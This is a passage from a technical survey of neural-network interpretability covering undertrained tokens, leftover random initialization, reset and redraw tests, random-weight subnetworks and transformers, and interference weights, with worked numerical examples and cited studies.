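3. Take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. They confirm a token as undertrained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

In OLMo 1.7, whose training data are public, the ranking tracked token frequency in training over ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as undertrained, and 175 of these were in the top 2% of the ranking.

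| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,277 | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.3% |

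Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer, but it was built from Pythia's training data, and OLMo has over ten times as many undertrained tokens. The number also depends on the model, since Gemma 2B has four times as many as Gemma 7B. The count for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the tokens tested failed and there are likely more beyond the 2% cutoff.

These counts cover models from 2024 and earlier, and later work has mostly developed other ways to detect such tokens, often called glitch tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three detection methods. GlitchHunter looks for clusters in the embeddings, GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and intermediate activations, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *GlitchPatch*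 (2026) is a repair method that changes how text is split around a glitch token and leaves the weights frozen.

Rare tokens have little effect on the output matrix, but very common ones can dominate it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of objectionable vocabulary along directions with large singular values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributes them to the vocabulary's frequency in the training data.

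## Testing whether leftover random weights do useful work

Weights that keep their random starting values can still be essential to a network. For example, the later layers of Staats and colleagues' partly frozen image classifier came to depend on the random layers before them.

### A fixed random layer with a trained readout

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons with incoming weights 0.8 and −0.5. We leave these at their random starting values and train only the two outgoing weights, with $|x|$ as the target. The first neuron is on when $x$ is positive and the second when $x$ is negative. Training ends with outgoing weights of 1.25 and 2, which make the network compute $|x|$ exactly. The table shows what happens if we change the random weights after training.

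| Change to the incoming weights | Output for $x=1$ | Output for $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redrawn as −0.4 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Redrawn, then outgoing weights retrained | 1 | 1 |

The new draw is as good as the old one, but the trained outgoing weights fit only the old one. However, with two neurons, both incoming weights have the same sign in half of all draws, and then no readout can produce $|x|$. With 20 neurons, all the incoming weights have the same sign in only about one in 500,000 draws.

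Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this idea into a practical method. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. This is slow for large datasets. Rahimi and Recht replaced the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$ with $D$ random waves:

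$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\bigl(\cos\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \dots,\ \cos\omega_D\!\cdot x,\ \sin\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \dots,\ \sin\omega_D\!\cdot x\bigr).$$

The entries of each vector $\omega_j$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The similarity of two inputs is then approximately

$$z(x)\cdot z(y) = \frac1D\sum_j \cos\bigl(\omega_j\cdot(x-y)\bigr) \approx k(x,y).$$

Two inputs at distance 1 have a kernel value of 0.607. If three random vectors $\omega_j$ give $\omega_j\cdot(x-y)$ values of 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, the cosines are 0.96, 0.36 and 0.70, and their average is 0.67. For any fixed pair of inputs, the average over $D$ random vectors differs from the kernel value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 1,000 random vectors, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1.3%.

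Rahimi and Recht trained only a linear readout on top of random features. On the Adult classification dataset, 500 random vectors gave a test error of 14.9%, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel method. On Forest Cover, 5,000 random vectors gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. They found that random features work best on tasks that require interpolating between examples and worse on tasks that require memorizing them.

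### Zero, shrink, redraw, reset

In a normally trained network, a matrix $W$ contains both learned and leftover parts. Let $R$ be the suspected residue. If we have $W_0$, we can use $R = cW_0$, where $c$ is the projection coefficient, or the frozen component if we know the input span. Four tests then show what the network does with it:

1. Zero it, which leaves $W - R$.
2. Shrink it by a factor such as 0.5, leaving the rest of $W$ alone.
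3. Redraw it. Replace $R$ with a new random matrix from the same distribution, and repeat with several seeds, since a single draw can be unusually good or bad.
4. Reset the layer. Replace all of $W$ with its own $W_0$, which also removes everything the layer learned.

After each change, we run the network on a stated set of inputs without retraining. If weight decay has shrunk the residue to 22% of its original size, a redraw at the original scale would be about 4.5 times too large, and that alone might cause the damage. Resetting to $W_0$ has the same problem, so $W_0$ multiplied by the survival factor (0.22 here) is also worth trying.

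The results of zeroing and redrawing have to be read together:

| Zeroing the residue | Redrawing it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | The residue is vestigial on these inputs |
| No effect | Hurts | The residue is silent, but a new draw would not be |
| Helps | No effect on average | The residue adds noise that nothing corrects |
| Hurts | No effect on average | Later layers need a signal of this size, but not these values |
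| Hurts | Hurts | Later layers use these particular values |

The dead neuron with all-negative weights in the first section is an example of the second row.

Shrinking the residue helps separate the effect of its scale from that of its pattern. If a normalization follows the layer, halving the whole matrix changes nothing, although redrawing it might badly hurt performance. Small reductions also keep activations close to those the later layers trained on, so they are less likely than zeroing to cause damage just because those layers receive unfamiliar input.

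Unlike the other three tests, resetting a layer shows whether the network needs what the layer learned. If redrawing the layer hurts performance and resetting it does not, the network uses the layer's specific random draw but can manage without its learned changes. If both hurt, the learned changes matter, and only redrawing $R$ alone can show whether the residue matters too. If neither hurts, the network can do without the layer's particular values.

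### Resetting and redrawing whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the comparison between resetting and redrawing in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They call the two operations re-initialization and re-randomization, and apply each to one layer of a trained image classifier while leaving the other layers unchanged.

Their clearest result came from a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights was also very harmful, but resetting any later layer had little effect. Although the network needed little of what the later layers had learned, neighboring layers therefore depended on those layers' particular initial values.

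Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values and found no obvious relation to how well the layer tolerated a reset, so smaller movement alone doesn't explain why later layers were more tolerant. Layers became more tolerant as the network grew wider and less tolerant on a harder task.

By contrast, in residual networks, whose blocks add their outputs to a running signal, the blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated a redraw. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the running signal dominates what these blocks add. The final classification layer, however, tolerated only a reset.

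They also compared resetting blocks after training with two changes made before training. They either froze most blocks at their random starting values or removed them. In both cases they kept the first block of each stage and trained it normally. The table gives error rates, and the resets column averages the results of resetting one block at a time.

| Dataset and network | Unchanged | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
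|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, networks did no better with the frozen random blocks than without them. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes, the random blocks cut the deepest network's error by almost 6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the blocks are needed for accuracy on ImageNet, but in ResNet-50 they raised the error by 3 points. Random blocks can evidently help, but they did so only in the deeper networks.

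Layers that can safely be reset to their starting values one at a time may not be safe to reset together, as with the free directions in the first section. A network with five hidden layers still performed well when any one layer above the first was reset, but not when all of them were. It also performed well when every other layer was reset, so about half of the layers could be reset at once.

The main experiments used neither weight decay nor batch normalization, unlike most real networks. Zhang and colleagues repeated some tests with both and still saw a clear contrast between sensitive and tolerant layers. These 2019 results are for image classifiers. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) ran the same tests on speech recognition models and found that resetting was typically only slightly better than redrawing. Larger models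 had more layers that tolerated either change.

Recent experiments on language models use variants of these tests. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) resets groups of neighboring layers in fine-tuned models to their pretrained weights, rather than to their random initial values. This finds the layers where fine-tuning made a difference, but does not test the effect of the original random initialization.

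*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to redrawing the weights at random. It groups the weights of a matrix into clusters that each share one value, then replaces those values with random ones. The damage is much smaller if the random values keep the clusters in their original order of size. In an early layer of one compressed model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 103 with the order kept and in the tens of thousands with the order broken. Even 103 reflects considerable damage, so the exact values mattered too. The test does not show whether training created the order or whether it survived from initialization.

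### Useful subnetworks of untrained weights

Reset experiments test whether random weights matter in a trained network. Other work examines how much a network can do if its weights never change. This work grew out of Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy.

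Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, looked for subnetworks that work with no change to their weights. Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%. It then trains the scores by gradient descent:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}.$$

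Here $w_{uv}$ is the fixed random weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A weight's score rises if its contribution pushes $v$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Unused weights also receive score updates, so they can be used again later.

On ImageNet, the selected subnetworks came close to trained networks with many fewer layers or weights:

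| Network | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random Gaussian weights, 30% selected | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random signs of equal size, 30% selected | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

Changing the distribution of the random weights made a difference of more than 5 points. Weights that all had the same magnitude and differed only in sign worked best. Wider networks also did better, even with the same number of selected weights, because they offer more subnetworks to choose from. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that their subnetworks depend on the weights, so a selection that works for one random draw of the weights is not meant to work for another.

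We can approximate a weight by selecting numbers from a random list and adding them. If the weight is 0.5 and the list is 0.31, −0.77, 0.92, −0.45, 0.63 and 0.18, we can keep 0.31 and 0.18, which sum to 0.49. Six numbers have 64 subsets and 20 have over a million, so the best available error shrinks exponentially as the list grows. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), Pensia and colleagues used this to prove that a random ReLU network can approximate any target network if it is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's size.

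Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proof to attention. Deleting entries from a single random matrix generally cannot produce an arbitrary target matrix. But query and key matrices act together as a product, so two random matrices can stand in for one target. To approximate attention over $d$-dimensional inputs with error $\epsilon$, the keys need a width of order

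$$d\,\log\!\left(d^{3/2}/\epsilon\right).$$

Halving the error adds only a fixed amount to the width. The theorem shows that a suitable selection exists but not how to find it, and the extension to whole transformers leaves out normalization layers.

Searches can find subsets of weights in random transformers that perform well. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused one random layer many times, selecting a different subset of its weights each time. With pretrained embeddings, the resulting model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's translation score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

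### Training only the normalization

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the batch normalization parameters of image networks and left every other weight, including the output layer, at its random starting value. Batch normalization standardizes each channel, then multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds a learned number $\beta$. Training only these numbers gives a network far less freedom than selecting among its random weights, which can involve millions of choices.

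When only 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters were trained, a ResNet-110 classified 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The fully trained network reached 93.3%, and guessing gives 10%. Accuracy rose to 82% with 866 layers. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 32% of images, and for up to 57% when the output layer was also trained. Training the output layer alone gave 2.7%.

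The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this. As a control, they trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower. They had to train between 8 and 16 weights per channel to match the accuracy from training $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Scaling or shifting a whole random feature is evidently more useful than adjusting a few of its weights.

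Between a quarter and a third of the $\gamma$ values ended with a magnitude below 0.01, and setting those to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. The random weights that feed these channels were no longer useful, while the network still relied on the equally random weights next to them. No test of the random weights alone could separate the two groups, because the difference lies entirely in $\gamma$.

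### Random transformers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings and froze everything in between at its random initial values. They tested two-layer models on adding numbers modulo 199, looking up the value attached to a marker in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy over ten seeds.

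| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 1,024, only output embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Marker lookup | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The last column resembles Rahimi and Recht's design, with a trained readout on fixed random features. It did not come close to solving any task except parentheses, so the input embeddings must be trained too. Zhong and Andreas explain the success of the full method as "subspace selection", in which the embeddings steer the activations into a few directions along which the random layers already compute something useful. A wide random network has many such directions.

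The resulting models resembled trained ones. On modular addition, the number embeddings formed circles, and on marker lookup, the attention patterns resembled those of induction heads. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.)

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze less of the network. In one version of a Llama-style model, only the query and key matrices stayed random. In another, the attention pattern was a fixed random matrix that did not depend on the input. The table gives log perplexity, the average loss per token, for two sets of English text.

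| Model | Wikipedia | Educational web pages | Accuracy on marker lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% |
| Random query and key matrices | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97.0% |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the second model as competitive, though its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22, clearly worse than the fully trained model's 16. It did form induction heads, which the model with the fixed attention pattern could not do because its attention could not depend on which tokens were present.

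Whether a network with random layers succeeds can depend on the particular random weights it starts with. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers with random feed-forward layers on modular addition. Models with gated feed-forward layers averaged 58.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 46 points over five seeds, while models with ordinary feed-forward layers averaged 3.9%. When the attention layers stayed random instead, both kinds of model reached 100%.

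### How much credit the random weights deserve

Selecting a subnetwork is a form of training. The edge-popup update is the ordinary gradient for a weight multiplied by the weight's value, so the search uses the same information from the data as normal training. The choice of which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can store up to about 61 million bits, which is ample room to encode a solution. *Double-Scoring* (2026), whose method finds such subnetworks more reliably, reports using essentially the same amount of computation as standard training. These results therefore don't show that an untrained network can already classify images.

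This objection is weaker for batch normalization, where the trained parameters were at most 0.64% of the total on CIFAR-10, and stronger for random transformers with wide embeddings. It applies even when no weights are trained. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer compute a kernel estimator, which predicts an average of known outputs, weighted toward those with similar inputs. The prompt then contains everything specific to the task, but the random weights still carry out the computation, and replacing them without changing the prompt could break it.

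The tasks may also be easy. Zhong and Andreas show that shallow circuits working in a few dimensions can solve all four of their algorithmic tasks. But their random models memorized only 4.5% of a table of random associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model of the same width. On simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trainable parameters had a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million parameters. A large fully trained model reached 1.35. CIFAR-10 is easy too, since linear models on fixed random features had already done well on it.

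A more basic limitation is that these experiments froze the random weights, which ordinary training can overwrite. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained models develop from the mechanisms they found in random ones. The experiments show that leftover weights can be useful, but the redraw and reset tests are needed to find out whether they are useful in a given model. The most direct evidence that leftover weights are useful after ordinary training comes from Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier, which is a small network trained on an easy task. Layers whose starting values have been erased by weight decay have no leftover random weights to test.

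### Mechanisms that run through noise

In the model with random query and key matrices, the induction heads use those matrices to match tokens, even though every test in the earlier sections would classify them as untouched by training. Their projection coefficient is 1, their spectra follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and their singular vectors look Gaussian.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. An attention head scores an earlier token by $q^\top B\,k$, where $q$ and $k$ are the activation vectors at the current and earlier tokens, and $B$ is the product of the query and key matrices. Suppose $B$ is random and never trains:

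$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -1.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the current token gives $q = (1,0)$ if it is "cat" and $(0,1)$ if it is "dog". If the rest of the network learns to give earlier occurrences of "cat" the vector $(0.49, -0.78)$ and those of "dog" the vector $(1.07, 0.29)$, the score is about 1 when the tokens match and about 0 when they don't. The head now detects exact matches, although $B$ contains no information about either word. The learned vectors are the columns of $B^{-1}$, so they look arbitrary too.

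The matching is visible only in the product along the whole path. $B$ alone looks like noise, and the learned vectors can't be decoded without it. Zhong and Andreas draw a similar conclusion from their random transformers. They warn that inspecting parameter matrices directly, without looking at behavior on natural data, may be a fundamentally limited way to characterize what a model learned.

It is therefore safer to multiply a random-looking matrix by the learned weights on either side before deciding that it has no function. Replacing $B$ with another random matrix of the same size gives an independent check. The singular values would look much the same, but the scores for "cat" and "dog" would no longer depend on whether the tokens matched.

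## How leftover structure misleads readings of weights

The previous section described a matrix that looked like noise but was useful to the network. A matrix can also look meaningful because of structure that the network never uses. Both problems affect the common ways of interpreting weights without running the model: listing the words that a matrix promotes, measuring its norm or rank, multiplying matrices from different layers, and comparing the weights of two models.

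### A large direction that no input activates

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the preceding layer always gives both inputs the same value, so $x = (t, t)$, and that the root mean square of $t$ is 3. The layer's output is then $(0,\ 0.8t)$. Suppose also that the first output raises the logits of "ship" and "harbor", and the second those of "seven" and "eight". The singular value decomposition has two pieces:

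| Input direction | Strength | Typical activation | Typical contribution | Words promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 4.24 | 0 | 0 | ship, harbor |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.57 | 4.24 | 2.4 | seven, eight |

On these inputs, the layer only promotes numbers. Ranking its components by strength makes it seem to be mostly about ships, because the ship component holds 98% of the squared norm.

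To account for the activations, we can compute $C$, the average of $xx^\top$ without subtracting the mean, and take the singular values of $W C^{1/2}$ instead of $W$. In this example, the singular values are 2.4 for the number direction and 0 for the ship direction, so the ranking reverses. If the two inputs sometimes differed a little, the ship direction would contribute, but it would overtake the number direction only if its typical activation exceeded 0.57.

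Training cannot remove the ship direction because its gradient is always zero. Even Adam does not change it here, because the two weights in each row receive identical gradients, so Adam changes them by equal amounts. Weight decay does shrink it, but if 22% survived, its strength would still be 0.93, more than that of the number direction. Real models also have small directions that matter, as Staats and colleagues found when they removed the smallest singular values from Pythia's feed-forward matrices.

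### Singular vectors as lists of words

The ship and number labels come from a common technique. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, we can multiply each of its output directions $u_k$ by the model's output embeddings and list the tokens with the highest logits. An informal forum write-up applied this to GPT-2 models and described most of the leading directions as interpretable. One direction of an attention head promoted words about fire. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* similarly uses the singular vectors of feed-forward matrices, as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions and tests them on standard tasks, including the one with the names Mary and John.

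In the forum write-up's control, random Gaussian matrices produced no meaningful groups of words, so a coherent list is some evidence that training shaped the direction, but not that the network still uses it. The ship direction could be left over from early training, when the two inputs still differed, and its word list would be just as coherent as the number direction's.

Undertrained tokens can also distort the lists. A token's logit along $u_k$ is proportional to the length of its output embedding, so a token with an unusually long embedding can appear near the top for many unrelated directions.

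The lists can hide learned structure too, because singular vectors are unstable when their strengths are nearly equal. Suppose training wrote two clean pieces of strength 3, one about dogs and one about taxes, and leftover randomness adds a tiny amount $\epsilon$ that connects them. In the coordinates of the two pieces, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & \epsilon \\ \epsilon & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

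The matrix's singular values are $3+\epsilon$ and $3-\epsilon$, and its singular vectors are equal mixtures of the two topics, however small $\epsilon$ is. Each vector then either promotes words about both dogs and taxes or promotes one topic and suppresses the other. The plane they span is still correct, so we should interpret such directions together. Inside the bulk of a 4,096-wide random matrix, neighboring singular values differ by only about 0.0005 on average, so almost any disturbance mixes their vectors.

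### Norm, effective rank and similarity

A layer can have a large norm or a high effective rank without having learned much. The table uses the 4,096-wide random matrix from earlier sections, with ten learned directions of strength 5 added. Effective rank is the entropy measure from the section on missing activation directions, applied here to the weights.

| What the matrix contains | Frobenius norm | Effective rank |
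|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 64 | 3,300 |
| Random start and ten learned directions | 66 | 3,300 |
| Start shrunk to 22%, and the same ten | 21 | 2,900 |
| Start shrunk to 0.1%, and the same ten | 16 | 19 |

The last three matrices learned the same thing, but their norms differ by a factor of four and their effective ranks by a factor of more than 150. Both measures mostly depend on how much of the random initialization remains. Someone comparing two models trained with different weight decay could conclude that one learned many more directions, when the only difference is leftover noise. A drop in effective rank during training can also mislead, because weight decay can cause it without any new learning.

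Comparing two models' weights directly can hide both differences and similarities in what they learned. Suppose two models start from the same random matrix, and each learns a different direction of strength 2. The cosine between their weights is 0.999. If they instead start from different seeds and learn the same direction, the cosine is 0.001, which is about four times the typical chance value for matrices of this size but would be easy to dismiss. Subtracting each model's own initial matrix $W_0$ changes the first cosine to about 0 and the second to about 1.

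The second case is also optimistic, because models trained from different seeds usually put the same feature in different neurons and along different directions of the residual stream. Their weights may not match at all even if the models compute the same thing. Before comparing the weights, we have to express them in terms of something the models share, such as tokens or matched features.

### Connections between layers

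Multiplying weights across layers gives the direct effect of one component on a later one. If a neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector both have length 1, their dot product measures how strongly the first neuron excites the second. But random vectors also have nonzero dot products. In an untrained model with a width of 4,096, a typical one is $1/64$, or 0.016. With 16,384 neurons in each layer, there are 268 million pairs, and the strongest connection would be about 0.09, six times the typical size. The strongest connections in an untrained model would therefore look like learned circuits.

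Trained networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it is another source of meaningless connections. The weight between two features, computed by multiplying the matrices along the path between them, is called a virtual weight. Because the features share dimensions, many pairs have large virtual weights that do nothing for the model or make it worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

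Olah and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied a small network that compresses its input $x$ and then reconstructs it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. If the network had enough dimensions, $U$ would be the identity matrix, and each feature would affect only itself. In the first experiment, 100 features had to share 20 dimensions.

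Five features can share two dimensions by pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature's weight to itself is 1, its weight to each neighbor is 0.31, and its weight to each of the other two is −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, an input containing only feature 1 gives 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, so the bias and the ReLU hide the interference. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. If each feature is independently active on 2% of inputs, this pair occurs on one input in 2,500, so the network can tolerate the error.

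Olah and colleagues describe two precise definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between the actual virtual weights and the ideal ones. The second counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero does not increase the loss. Both require a lot of computation in a large model.

When the network was trained twice from different seeds, the useful virtual weights agreed between the two models but the interference weights did not. In the pentagon, a feature's weight to itself would be about 1 in both models, but its weight to another feature could be 0.31 in one and −0.81 in the other, because the two features might be neighbors in only one of the models.

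The useful and interference weights could be told apart by size in this simple model, but their sizes overlapped in a harder one. The harder model had to imitate a sparse random matrix instead of the identity, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to give its claims low confidence.

### Interference in a trained language model

In a later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a real but tiny language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with a residual width of 256 and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a dictionary of 4,096 features trained to predict the layer's output from its input, and kept the remaining error as a correction. They multiplied out every path between tokens,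 positions, features and output logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb E\bigl[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of token $j$. Suppose two weights have sources that are active at size 1 on one token in 1,000. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.00072. A weight of 6 to a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.00000018, about 4,000 times less, although the weight is twice as large.

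Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight it is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + s w\,\mathbf 1[j \text{ is the correct next token}]\bigr].$$

If token $j$ never follows the source, the second term is always zero and the first is negative for any positive weight, so a positive weight can only hurt.

For example, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked all the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the top tokens were all plausible capital-letter continuations.

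Some large weights were helpful, including the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which connected it to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Neither size nor effectiveness perfectly separated helpful and harmful weights, which were mixed together at moderate effectiveness. But the most effective weights overall were helpful, and in each type of connection the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one.

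Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by the size of the virtual weights worked much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, so keeping only the helpful ones would still leave many more weights than the original model has parameters. But about 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, although removing many weights at once could have effects that the individual scores don't capture.

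Large connections can also cancel, as they do for one feature in the same model. The feature fires on newlines in code, but its largest positive inputs came from position embeddings. The position signal reached it both directly and through attention, and when Turner and colleagues plotted one contribution against the other, the slope was −0.993. The two contributions added up to a nearly constant value, so the largest weights had almost no effect on when the feature fired.

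### Interference or leftover initialization?

Interference and initialization residue both create connections that don't help the model. Residue is random because training never overwrote it. Interference comes from learned features that share dimensions, and it exists even if every weight has changed.

Weight decay shrinks connections left over from random initialization, but it doesn't remove the weights between neighboring features in the pentagon. If neither of two matrices ever receives a gradient, their product shrinks by the square of the factor for each matrix, so if each keeps 22% of its size, the product keeps about 5%. In the pentagon, decay may shorten the feature vectors somewhat, but gradients keep restoring them, and the weight between neighbors stays at 31% of each feature's weight to itself, however long training runs.

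| Test | Initialization residue | Interference weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with $W_0$ | overlaps with the model's own starting weights | need not overlap |
| Train with more weight decay | shrinks relative to the learned weights | lasts as long as the features do |
| Train from another seed | changes | changes |
| Measure the activations | often acts on weak or absent directions | acts on directions that the features use |
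| Redraw it | no effect if it is vestigial | impossible without moving learned features |

The third row means that comparing two seeds can't distinguish residue from interference. Training from the same seed on different data is more informative because it keeps the residue the same. Some interference might also persist, since the starting weights influence where features end up.

Some of the virtual weights in the Anthropic study could therefore be left over from initialization. The training run had no weight decay and lasted only 11,933 steps. A projection that keeps the weights at unit norm would have shrunk the starting values somewhat as updates accumulated, but nothing else erased them along directions with little gradient. Turner and colleagues attribute the connection from "IN" to "utions" to superposition, since they see no reason for it to be large if each virtual weight could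 be trained separately. Part of it could still be chance overlap between the two tokens' starting vectors. Once the predicted probability of "utions" after "IN" is small, the gradient that would remove the overlap is small too. Recomputing the virtual weight with the starting embeddings would show how much of it was present at initialization.

This doesn't affect the pruning results, because the weights are idle whatever their origin. It does matter if we want to fix the cause, since more weight decay would reduce the residue but not the interference.

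### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge an interpretability method by whether people or language models can make sense of its results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard with random controls. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

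| Version | What it keeps from training |
|---|---|
| Trained | everything |
| Step 0 | nothing |
| All weights redrawn | the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| All weights redrawn except the embeddings | the same, plus the embeddings themselves |
| Noise control | the weights, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, basing each description on examples of text that activated the feature. It then had to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, the randomized models scored close to the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomized models was larger for the smallest models.

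A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, and its random layers largely preserve the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on one particular word, and "fires on this word" is an accurate description of that feature. The noise control suggests that this consistency explains the high scores, because the control removes it and the scores fall sharply.

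Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from randomized models, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

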